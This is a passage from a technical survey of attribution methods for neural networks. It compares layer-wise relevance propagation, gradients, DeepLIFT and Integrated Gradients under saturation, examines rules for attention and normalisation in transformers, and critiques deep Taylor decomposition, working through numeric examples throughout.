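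The main experiments do not include the gamma rule, and the theorem does not apply to it directly because it allows negative shares. In the example with units A and B, the initial difference of 2 becomes 2.9 after one layer with $\gamma = 1$ and 1.2 with $\gamma = 10$, and it approaches the positive-only result of 1 as $\gamma$ grows. A small $\gamma$ should therefore preserve more information about the later layers than a large one, but how much remains in a deep network has to be measured. A large $\varepsilon$ also keeps negative shares, so the theorem doesn't cover it either.

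Another remedy is to change the quantity that LRP explains. A class score can rise because of evidence that several classes share, so in their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues also explained how probable a class was relative to all the others. In a picture with a passenger car and a locomotive, both counted in favour of the "passenger car" score, but the locomotive counted against that class under the relative measure. Sixt and colleagues examined two related methods. Contrastive LRP computes complete positive-only maps for the chosen class and for all the other classes, and subtracts one from the other. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation also uses the positive-only rule, but changes it in the last fully connected layer alone, where it subtracts the evidence from negative weights. Sixt and colleagues agreed that this change makes maps more specific to a class, but concluded that neither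 method removes the underlying convergence. They expect the Excitation Backpropagation maps for different classes to become alike again in a network with more fully connected layers.

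## What happens to gradients and relevance when units saturate?

A saturated unit barely responds to small changes in its input, so its slope is close to zero. Advocates of relevance often cite this as a reason to avoid gradients, but whether relevance does better depends on the unit's output. A tanh unit with a pre-activation of 3 is nearly flat but outputs 0.995, so the epsilon rule still passes relevance through it. A ReLU with a pre-activation of −3 is also flat, but it outputs zero, so the epsilon rule assigns it no relevance.

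### A flat unit with a large output

Suppose an input passes through three tanh units in series, each with a pre-activation of 3. The gradient multiplies the three slopes $f'(z)$, and the epsilon rule multiplies the three output-to-input ratios $f(z)/z$:

$$0.00987^3 \approx 0.000001, \qquad 0.3317^3 \approx 0.0365$$

The weights also enter the calculation. Without biases, an input of 3 with a weight of 1 gives the first unit a total input of 3, and the next two weights must be about 3.015 to give the other two units the same total input. The output is 0.995. Gradient times input is about 0.00003, while the epsilon rule assigns the input the whole output, 0.995, as relevance. Removing the input lowers the output from 0.995 to 0, so relevance is the correct measure of contribution here.

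The tiny gradient is also correct. Halving the input from 3 to 1.5 lowers the output by only about 0.0001, so the output barely depends on the exact size of the input.

An example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* corresponds to the curve $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. The output rises by 0.993 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so gradient times input accounts for about 3% of the rise. Multiplying the input by the output-to-input ratio instead accounts for all of it, because $f(0) = 0$.

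### A flat output behind a ReLU that is off

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the ReLU's pre-activation is −1, so the ReLU is off and the gradient is zero.

The epsilon rule also assigns the input zero relevance. It starts with a relevance of 1 at the output, where the weighted sum is 0 from the ReLU plus 1 from the bias. The bias therefore receives all the relevance. Leaving the bias out of the denominator doesn't help, because the ReLU's contribution is still zero. The gamma and alpha-beta rules can't pass relevance through the ReLU either, since they also multiply by its activation.

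Sundararajan and colleagues write that LRP handles this problem by taking large, discrete steps instead of slopes. This is true for the tanh units, where $f(z)/z$ is the average slope between zero and $z$, but not for the epsilon rule on their example. The ReLU in that example is on when the input is zero, and the rule does not compare the current state with that one.

The same thing happens with two inputs in an example from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*:

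$$y = \min(1, i_1 + i_2) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$$

At (1, 1) the ReLU is off, so the gradient is (0, 0) and the epsilon rule again assigns all the relevance to the bias. Leave-one-out also gives (0, 0), because either input alone brings the output to 1. Only removing both inputs lowers the output to 0.

An inactive ReLU can therefore matter to the output. Nyiri and Gibaru repeat this point as a criticism of gradient methods before turning to LRP. But LRP-0 and the rule they propose to replace it have the same weakness, because both rules multiply by each unit's activation.

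### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT solves the problem by comparing the run on the input with a run on a baseline. At each activation function, its Rescale rule uses the finite-difference factor given earlier, $m = (f(z) - f(\bar z))/(z - \bar z)$, where bars mark values from the baseline run. For a weighted sum, the factor is the weight, as in backpropagation. DeepLIFT multiplies the factors along each route from an input to the output, sums these products over all routes, and multiplies the total by $x_i - \bar x_i$.

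In both examples, a baseline of zero puts the ReLU's pre-activation at 1 and its output at 1. At the actual input these values are −1 and 0, so the factor is

$$m = \frac{0 - 1}{-1 - 1} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The weights into and out of the ReLU are both −1. The single input in the first network has changed by 2, so it gets $2 \times (-1) \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-1) = 1$. Each input in the second network has changed by 1 and gets 0.5.

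Comparing the two runs can also show that switching a ReLU off lowered the output. In an example from *Not Just a Black Box*, the output is 0.5 at the baseline and 0.1 at the actual input, where a ReLU is off and both gradients are zero. DeepLIFT divides the change of −0.4 into −0.13 and −0.27.

The paper also tested DeepLIFT on a network that classified 200-letter DNA sequences. A sequence belonged to the positive class only if it contained both GATA and CAGATG. In the one sequence shown in the paper, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA. This fits the saturation argument, but a single sequence chosen by the method's developers is weak evidence, and the comparison does not establish that saturation caused the difference.

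### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the ordinary derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x + t(x - \bar x)\big)\,dt$$

In both examples the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the change in each input gives 1 for the first network and (0.5, 0.5) for the second.

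These scores add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the input:

$$\sum_i R_i = S(x) - S(\bar x)$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It resembles conservation, but the scores add up to a difference between two outputs, so none of the total has to be assigned to the bias. Completeness implies a weaker requirement, which they call Sensitivity(a). If the input and baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. The gradient fails this requirement at $x = 2$.

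| Method | $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at 2 | $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Epsilon rule | 0 (bias: 1) | (0, 0) (bias: 1) |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | (0, 0) |
| DeepLIFT, baseline zero | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline zero | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley value | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree here because the network has only one ReLU. In larger networks they can differ, since DeepLIFT averages the slope of each unit separately and Integrated Gradients averages the slope of the whole network. Ancona and colleagues found that the two were highly correlated on most of the networks they tested. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass, while Sundararajan and colleagues say Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 calls to the network.

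### How the two methods can fail

Both methods' scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the first example is 1.5 instead of 0, the output stays at 1 all the way from the baseline to the input, so both methods give the input a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image. For DNA, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* reports sensible results with either the average letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the sequence as the baseline.

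Integrated Gradients also needs enough steps. Evaluating the slope of $1 - e^{-5x}$ only at the input gives 0.034, the same as gradient times input. Taking the slope at the end of each of 20 equal steps gives 0.87, and using 300 steps gives 0.985, still slightly below the true 0.993. Taking the slope in the middle of each step gives 0.99 with only 20 steps.

Attributions are harder to compute accurately when the input is near a threshold. The function $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ outputs 0.01 at $x = 10.01$. Gradient times input assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias, although the input's score is zero just below the threshold. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline assigns 0.01 to the input, as does the exact integral of the gradient from zero to the input. But a sum over 100 equal steps that uses the gradient at the end of each step gives about 0.1, ten times too much, because only the last point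 is above the threshold and its gradient is applied to the whole final step.

Integrated Gradients doesn't satisfy completeness for a step unit, however many integration steps the software uses. The temperature alarm's output changes from 0 to 1 between 0 and 80 degrees, but its slope is zero on both sides of the jump, so the integral is 0 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues state in a footnote that the function must be continuous and that the points where its partial derivatives are discontinuous must have measure zero. ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling meet this condition, but step units don't.

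DeepLIFT gives the temperature the correct score of 1 because it uses only the outputs at 0 and 80 degrees. With several inputs, however, its finite ratio can produce misleading scores for individual inputs. For a step unit with its threshold at zero, no bias and a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives the same scores as LRP-0, including the 800 and −796 for inputs of 2 and −1.99, which add up to the correct total of 4.

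DeepLIFT can even get the total wrong when a network multiplies two units together. Ancona and colleagues give the example

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\text{ReLU}(x_2)$$

At (2, 1) both ReLUs output 1, so $h = 1$, and at the zero baseline $h = 0$. The version of DeepLIFT that Ancona and colleagues analysed treats each ReLU's output as a fixed multiplier for the other. It gives both inputs a score of 1, for a total of 2, although $h$ changes by only 1. Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25. *Not Just a Black Box* has a separate rule for products that splits the joint change equally between the two factors, giving 0.5 and 0.5, but software that leaves this rule out can count the product twice. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT without such a rule failed to produce meaningful results on recurrent networks, which use multiplication to control what information is kept.

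Researchers don't always agree on what counts as a failure. For $\min(i_1, i_2)$ with a zero baseline, both methods give all the credit to the smaller input. For inputs of 1 and 3, that gives (1, 0), while the Shapley value is (0.5, 0.5). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* calls the first answer misleading, because both inputs matter to the minimum, and proposes another rule, RevealCancel, which approximates the Shapley value more closely. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the preference between the two answers in this example as somewhat subjective.

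Saturation at the final layer also makes scores depend on redundancy. *Not Just a Black Box* gives the example of a sigmoid applied to the sum of two inputs. With a baseline of zero, an input of 100 gets a score of 0.5 if the other input is 0, but only 0.25 if both are 100. The paper recommends explaining the sum before the sigmoid, where an input of 100 always gets 100. This avoids the shrinking scores, but it explains a sum that keeps growing after the probability has stopped changing.

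### When zero is the right answer

The gradient of $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$ at (1, 1) is zero because no small change in either input affects the output. Zero is the right answer for a user who wants to know how sensitive the prediction is. Even removing one input leaves the output at 1, so a relevance score of 0.5 would be a poor guide to what happens if one of two sensors fails.

Sensitivity(a) compares the input with a baseline, so it is a requirement for measures of contribution. The gradient violates it, which makes the gradient a bad measure of contribution but doesn't make the derivative wrong.

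Still, many users need to distinguish evidence that is more than sufficient from evidence that the network never uses, and a zero gradient does not let them do so. If the network had a third input that it ignored, that input would have a gradient of zero, just like $i_1$ and $i_2$. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients can separate the two cases, as long as the baseline lies outside the flat region.

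### Saturated attention in transformers

Transformers have a built-in source of saturation. An attention head computes a score $s_j$ for each position $j$ in the text by comparing two lists of numbers, a query and a key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights $p_j$ that add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of a third list, the values:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_j} = p_j(1 - p_j), \qquad \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial s_j} = -p_j p_k \quad (k \ne j)$$

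*Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) notes that all these derivatives vanish when one weight is close to 1 and the others are close to 0, a state called near-one-hot attention. This can happen quickly. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) gives a bound for $T$ positions in which the largest score exceeds all others by a gap $\Delta$:

$$1 - p_1 \le (T - 1)e^{-\Delta}$$

If the highest attention score among 1,000 positions exceeds every other by at least 12, the other 999 positions share at most about 0.6% of the weight, and the derivative of the largest weight with respect to its own score is at most about 0.006. *Echo* (2026) proves that with exactly one-hot attention and fixed keys and values, the derivative of the head's output with respect to the query is zero. The derivative with respect to the selected value is still 1, so the gradient can show what information the head copied but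 not why it selected that position.

Trained models can reach this state. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), a model with a single attention head put nearly all its attention weight on the first position at every position except a special trigger position, with almost no variation across 1,000 test examples. The model was small and its task artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how common near-one-hot attention is in large language models.

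Activation patching measures a component's effect by replacing its value with its value from a different prompt and rerunning the model. This is slow for large models, so attribution patching estimates the effect by multiplying the change in the component's value by the gradient. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching greatly underestimated the effects of many queries and keys, often those where patching caused a large change in attention.

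Their solution resembles DeepLIFT's, but they apply it only to the softmax. They recompute the attention weights with the patched query or key, and multiply the actual change in the weights by the gradient that follows:

$$(p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}})\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the model's behaviour. This calculation removed many of the underestimates and took less compute than two extra forward passes for all queries and keys together. It can still fail if a later part of the network is saturated, because it uses an ordinary gradient from the attention weights onwards.

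A very small attention weight has the same problem. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight $p$ becomes large only after its score rises by about $\log(1/p)$. For a weight of 0.001, the score must rise by about 6.9, which brings the weight to about 0.5. The slope at the starting point predicts that the same change in score would increase the weight by only 0.007.

Recent work often uses Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it instead of plain gradients to find which connections in a language model produce a behaviour, citing saturation as the reason. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies it to the softmax alone to explain a single attention weight. The integration path starts with all scores at zero, where every position has equal weight, and the paper approximates the integral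 with 64 steps.

*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a straight path is not enough. When a language model had to choose the right name to complete a sentence, the gradient for one connection was close to zero at the original input and along the first and last fifths of the straight path. The paper proposes a path that follows the model's gradients instead. It reports that the connections selected this way reproduce the model's behaviour up to 17.7% better than those selected by earlier gradient methods.

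Integrated Gradients can still be accurate when part of the path is flat. In both ReLU examples, half the path was flat and the scores were exact. Flat stretches waste steps, though, which matters when there are only five, as in Zhang and colleagues' test. Their method also multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference even though its path isn't straight, so the completeness proof for Integrated Gradients doesn't cover it.

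### Zero gradients without a saturated weight

The gradient can also vanish when no attention weight is near 0 or 1 at the positions that matter. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. If two positions hold the same information, lowering the score of one shifts its weight to the other, and the output hardly changes. With $g_j$ for the derivative of the output with respect to weight $p_j$, the derivative with respect to the score is

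$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_j} = p_j\sum_{k \ne j} p_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

When all positions with substantial weight have the same $g$, their differences are zero and only positions with tiny weights remain in the sum.

Suppose three positions have scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The first two attention weights are about 0.498 each, and the output is 0.997. Setting either of the first two scores to zero lowers the output by only 0.003, but setting both to zero lowers it by 0.33. Multiplying each of the first two scores by its derivative gives about 0.008, which is consistent with the small effect of changing one score but misses the larger effect of changing both. This is the attention version of $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$, where either input was enough by itself.

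Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the 1% of attention weights that mattered most. They found them in every input, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and data set. The counts also depend on the cut-offs they chose for collecting examples, such as a minimum weight of 0.01.

To capture the joint effect, they divide the attention scores by 2 before computing the softmax derivatives, which makes the weights more equal. They combine this with two other changes to backpropagation. But the softmax change often made little difference when they scored the words of a text. On a set of yes-or-no questions with a small Llama model, they measured how far the prediction falls without the top-scoring words. The result was 0.69 with all three changes and 0.68 without the softmax change. It dropped to 0.36 without one of the other two changes and to 0.45 without the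 other.

They also warn against measuring the joint effect when an intervention would change only one attention score, because the small individual effect is then the correct answer. Relevance rules don't avoid the difficulty either, since *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) identifies the softmax step as a major source of error in LRP for transformers.

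## Where do derivatives and arbitrary choices return in relevance methods?

LRP divides a weighted sum in proportion to its terms. Transformers also contain products of two signals, softmaxes, and normalization layers, which rescale their inputs by the inputs' own spread. None of these operations has separate terms to divide, so researchers have added LRP rules for them, and some of the rules use derivatives.

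Even the product 2 × 3 = 6 has no obvious split between its factors. Setting either factor to 0 lowers the product to 0, so leave-one-out gives each factor a score of 6. Gradient times input gives the same scores, because the derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor. The two scores add up to 12, twice the output. Conservation requires a total of 6, but (3, 3), (0, 6) and (6, 0) all satisfy it.

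### Normalisation layers

Some early image networks contained local renormalisation layers, which scale a unit down when its neighbours are active:

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\right)^c}$$

The sum includes unit $k$ itself, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) proposed a rule based on a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and derivatives at a chosen point. They offered this approach for "differentiable neurons". They also repeated that LRP does not use gradients, which is true of LRP's rules for weighted sums but not of the new rule.

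The result depends on where one takes the derivatives. One candidate is an input in which only unit $k$ is active, but all the neighbours' derivatives are zero there, so the neighbours would get no relevance. Binder and colleagues took the derivatives at the actual input instead:

$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1 + b x_k^2)^c} - 2bc\sum_{j\ne k}\frac{x_k x_j^2}{\left(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}$$

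If $b$ and $c$ are 1, and unit $k$ and its only neighbour both have a value of 1, the output is 0.333. The formula gives 0.5 for unit $k$ and −0.222 for the neighbour, which add up to only 0.278. Rescaling them to conserve relevance gives unit $k$ 180% of the relevance and the neighbour −80%. The other expansion point gives 100% and 0%, the same as treating the whole normalisation as a constant factor.

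Binder and colleagues compared their Taylor rule with that simpler treatment by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with random colours and measuring how fast the class score fell. On two large image collections, the result depended on the rule and settings used in the rest of the network. The Taylor rule was clearly better with the epsilon rule when $\varepsilon$ was 0.01 or 1, but worse when $\varepsilon$ was 100. It made little difference with the alpha-beta rule.

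Transformers use a different normalisation, called LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\eta + \text{Var}(x)}}$$

The small constant $\eta$ prevents division by zero. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that gradient times input keeps only a fraction $\eta/(\eta + \text{Var}(x))$ of the total relevance at this layer. With a variance of 1 and $\eta = 0.00001$, that is about 0.001%. The rest is lost because doubling all the inputs hardly changes the output, so the output has almost no slope in the direction of the input.

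Their remedy is to treat LayerNorm's divisor as a constant. LayerNorm then becomes a weighted sum, and LRP-0 can divide its relevance among the inputs. But the explanation then leaves out the effect that an input has by changing the variance.

### Gates in recurrent networks

An LSTM network reads a text word by word and uses gates to control what it remembers. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another signal, the source. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) assigns all the relevance of the product to the source and none to the gate.

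The argument for giving all the relevance to the source and none to the gate is that the gate has already had its effect during the prediction. If the source is 5 and the gate is 0.1, the next layer receives only 0.5, and the product gets correspondingly little relevance from above. The rule needs no derivative and conserves total relevance exactly. But a word whose only effect is to close the gate on another word's signal gets no relevance, although removing it would change the output. In a real LSTM, each word also feeds source signals and can receive relevance through them.

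Arras and colleagues also left a choice open in their rule for ordinary weighted sums. By default, the bias keeps its share of the relevance, but a switch makes the rule divide that share equally among the inputs instead, so even an input of zero gets a score.

### Two rules for attention

An attention head outputs $o = \sum_j p_j v_j$, where $p_j$ are the softmax weights and $v_j$ are the values. Each token can affect the output through both its value and the weights. Ali and colleagues showed that gradient times input generally fails to conserve relevance here too. In a simplified case, the error depends on the covariance between the scores and the tokens.

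CP-LRP ("conservative propagation") treats the attention weights as constants. The head is then a weighted sum of the values, and LRP-0 divides the relevance among those values. The queries and keys that produced the weights receive no relevance, just like the gates in an LSTM.

CP-LRP requires very little code because the programmer only has to mark the attention weights and LayerNorm divisors as constants and then run gradient times input. In all other layers, Ali and colleagues propagated ordinary gradients, so the slopes of activation functions still affected the explanation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) instead passes relevance unchanged through each activation function, as standard LRP does. The paper notes that early versions of LRP for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks.

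Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) introduced AttnLRP, which also assigns relevance to the attention weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* reports that they considered CP-LRP unfaithful because it ignores relevance through these weights. AttnLRP splits each product $p_j v_j$ equally between the weight and the value. Each factor receives half of its gradient times input, so the two shares add up to the product.

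The weights' relevance must then pass through the softmax. AttnLRP uses a first-order Taylor expansion at the actual scores:

$$R_{s_j} = s_j\sum_k \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial s_j}\,\frac{R_{p_k}}{p_k} = s_j\left(R_{p_j} - p_j\sum_k R_{p_k}\right)$$

The middle expression contains the partial derivatives of the softmax. Substituting their formulas gives the expression on the right, which shows no derivatives. AttnLRP therefore still depends on the softmax being differentiable, and it is affected by saturation, so almost no relevance reaches the scores when attention is near one-hot.

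If two positions have attention scores of 2 and 0 and values of 3 and 1, their attention weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is about 2.76. We can set the output's relevance to the same number.

| Recipient | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Value at position 1 | 2.64 | 1.32 |
| Value at position 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Score at position 1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Score at position 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Not passed on | 0 | 1.17 |

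The equal split conserves relevance locally, but the softmax formula generally does not, although *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* describes the AttnLRP rules as doing so. Here the weights receive a total relevance of 1.38 and pass 0.21 on to the scores. The rest belongs to the constant term of the Taylor expansion, which the formula leaves out. If all scores were zero, the formula would pass on no relevance.

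How AttnLRP divides relevance between the scores is also partly arbitrary. Adding 1 to both scores doesn't change the attention weights or the output, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. But it changes the relevances of the two scores from 0.21 and 0 to 0.31 and −0.10. This happens because AttnLRP multiplies by the scores themselves, which makes zero the reference, although zero is not a special value in the softmax.

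AttnLRP divides each attention score's relevance equally between the query and the key. Users face a trade-off between AttnLRP and CP-LRP, since only AttnLRP can explain why a head attended to a position, but it has to approximate the softmax. CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on the language model BERT.

Both approaches remain in use. *Playing the network backward* (2026) lists another recent method, DAVE, that also holds the attention weights and LayerNorm statistics constant. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a form of AttnLRP by multiplying the input by a gradient, with modified derivatives at the activation functions, attention and normalisation. It then uses a relevance method to measure sensitivity, by substituting the average size of these relevance scores for the average squared derivative.

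The user must also decide which inputs to count. A transformer receives each token's position as well as its identity, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls attribution to position the missing ingredient in explanations of transformers. If position is assigned relevance and the user drops it, the word scores alone no longer add up to the output.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

In 2015, Montavon and co-workers introduced deep Taylor decomposition, a theory meant to justify LRP's rules. Other researchers have cited it as a reason to trust LRP. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) takes its rules from AttnLRP and still presents them within this theory.

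The idea is to explain a unit by comparing its input $x$ with a nearby root point $\tilde x$, at which the unit's output is zero. For a ReLU that is on, the derivative along input $i$ is the weight $w_i$, so the first-order Taylor expansion gives each input

$$R_i = w_i\,(x_i - \tilde x_i)$$

and these scores add up to the unit's output. At the root point the ReLU is at its kink and has no derivative, so the theory uses the slope from the side where the unit is on.

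A unit usually has many root points. The unit $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 1 at (2, 1), and every point with $x_1 = x_2$ can serve as a root point. Four familiar rules correspond to four of these points.

| Rule | Root point | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Positive-only | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |

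The squared-weights rule uses the root closest to the input. It gives $x_2$ a positive score because $x_2$ is lower at the input than at this root, and lowering $x_2$ raises the output. LRP-0 uses a different root, where $x_2$ is lower than at the input, so it gives $x_2$ a negative score. Each score is correct relative to its own root, but the theory doesn't determine which root to use.

Sixt and Landgraf's *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) found no principled way to choose a root. The original theory based the choice on the range of possible inputs, but several roots can lie within the same range. A later overview by Montavon and co-workers recommended inspecting the network's layers and asking people which explanation they find easiest to understand. Unlike the Shapley value, deep Taylor decomposition has no set of conditions that singles out one way to divide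 the prediction among the inputs.

The theory applies the same expansion to a deep network one layer at a time, starting from the output. It was supposed to avoid the gradient's problems, including shattering, but Sixt and Landgraf argue that it can't do this for ReLU networks. A first-order Taylor expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. They prove that going layer by layer doesn't enlarge this region. In deep networks the regions can be tiny, so a valid root may have to be very close to the input.

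People apply these rules without checking whether the roots meet this condition. Sixt and Landgraf computed the roots for a small three-layer ReLU network with random weights, using 1,000 random inputs. A root in the same region as the input must have the same gradient as the input. Every rule they tested produced roots that failed this check. Some roots had exactly the same network output as the input, so comparing the input with them explains nothing about the output. The network was untrained, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules don't guarantee valid roots.

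If the roots do stay in the right region, the result depends on whether they move with the input. Sixt and Landgraf prove that when the roots are locally constant, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root. If that root is zero and has zero relevance, this is again gradient times input.

If the roots move with the input, their own derivatives enter the calculation. In the simplest case, with one unit per layer, the slope passed down changes from $f'(a)$ to

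$$f'(a)\left(1 - \tilde a'(a)\right)$$

where $a$ is the unit's input and $\tilde a(a)$ is the root chosen for it. A root that moves at the same rate as the input gives a slope of zero, and one that moves twice as fast reverses its sign. Since the theory hardly restricts how roots may move, Sixt and Landgraf conclude that it can justify virtually any explanation.

Once a user has chosen the positive-only rule, it gives one set of scores for each network and input, so they can't produce whatever heatmap they like. In practice, LRP avoids differentiating the roots by assuming that each unit's relevance is its activation multiplied by a positive constant. Sixt and Landgraf point out that this factor can be constant only within a linear region. Their critique means the theory is no longer a reason to trust a rule, but the rule could still do well in tests.

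They also considered smooth activation functions, such as softplus, which have no separate linear regions. Any point could serve as a root, but each layer would add another order of derivative, up to the tenth derivative in a ten-layer network. The theory would then need far more derivatives than gradient saliency does, even though the method is known for not needing them.

In a further experiment, Sixt and Landgraf tested the positive-only rule, which the theory supports. They trained a network to answer questions about pictures of simple objects and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps changed with the question but looked the same for the correct answer and a wrong one. A heatmap can therefore highlight the object a question is about without reflecting how the network chose its answer.

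### Same function, different explanations

Two networks can compute the same function through different operations. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that such networks should get the same explanation, a requirement called implementation invariance. The gradient satisfies this requirement wherever the gradient exists, because a derivative depends only on the function. LRP can violate it because LRP uses the values inside the network.

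For any $x$ from 0 upwards, the following two networks have the same output:

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

(They differ for negative $x$, but another ReLU around the first expression would remove the difference without affecting the scores below.) At $x = 2$, both output 1. In the first network, the only ReLU outputs 0, as in the earlier example of saturation. In the second, the ReLUs output 2 and 1, so LRP-0 gives them relevances of 2 and −1.

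The first ReLU in the second network passes its relevance of 2 to $x$. The other ReLU has a weighted input of 2, a bias of −1 and a relevance of −1. If the denominator leaves out the bias, this ReLU passes all of its relevance to $x$, whose total relevance is then 1. If the denominator includes the bias, the ReLU passes −2 to $x$ and 1 to the bias, so the total for $x$ is 0.

| Method at $x = 2$ | $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ |
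|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| LRP-0, bias in the denominator | 0 | 0 |
| LRP-0, bias left out | 0/0, undefined | 1 |
| Positive-only rule, bias counted | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline zero | 1 | 1 |

The epsilon rule would change the undefined score to 0, which still differs from 1. On ReLU networks, LRP-0 with the bias included equals gradient times input away from kinks, so it is implementation-invariant there.

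An explanation for someone studying a network's internal mechanism can reasonably depend on how the network works. But the scores in the table are supposed to show how much $x$ contributed to the output, and the two outputs are identical for every non-negative $x$.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* shows that AttnLRP's rule for products has the same problem. Its example is the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), which outputs 24. If the network first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$, the rule splits the 24 equally between $x_3$ and the product $x_1x_2$, then splits the product's 12 equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$, the scores are (12, 6, 6).

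Leave-one-out gives (24, 24, 24) in both cases, since setting any factor to zero makes the output zero. The Shapley value is (8, 8, 8), because with a baseline of zero, only the last factor added changes the output. AttnLRP's rule treats the factors differently only because of the order in which the network multiplies them.

The paper also tested this on linear attention, a form of attention without a softmax. Its output is $QK^\top V$, the product of the query, key and value matrices, and is the same whether $QK^\top$ or $K^\top V$ is computed first. With the equal split, computing $QK^\top$ first gives half of the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, while computing $K^\top V$ first gives half to the queries.

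For the test, You et al. used two small networks with the same weights but different orders of multiplication. The networks classified handwritten digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. The pixel scores from AttnLRP had a correlation of only 0.79 between the two networks, compared with 1 for both Integrated Gradients and leave-one-out.

Invariance alone did not make the scores agree with the effects of removal. AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other, while Integrated Gradients had a correlation of −0.37 for both. Leave-one-out is also an incomplete standard, because removing single pixels misses joint effects. In ordinary attention, the softmax separates the two multiplications, which prevents this reordering. The 0.79 therefore shows a weakness in the product rule but does not measure the size of the error in a typical language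 model.

### Rewriting the network first

The usual reply to such examples is canonisation, which converts networks into a standard form before explaining them. This works well for batch normalisation in image networks. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each signal by a fixed number and adds another, so a programmer can merge it into the weights and bias of the neighbouring layer. Networks with separate and merged normalisation then get the same explanation.

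LayerNorm can't be merged this way because it computes its mean and variance afresh for each input. Canonisation also doesn't change the two ReLU networks above. Neither has adjacent linear layers to merge, and they still have different numbers of ReLUs. A complete solution would need one standard form for each function, not just for a few common layers.

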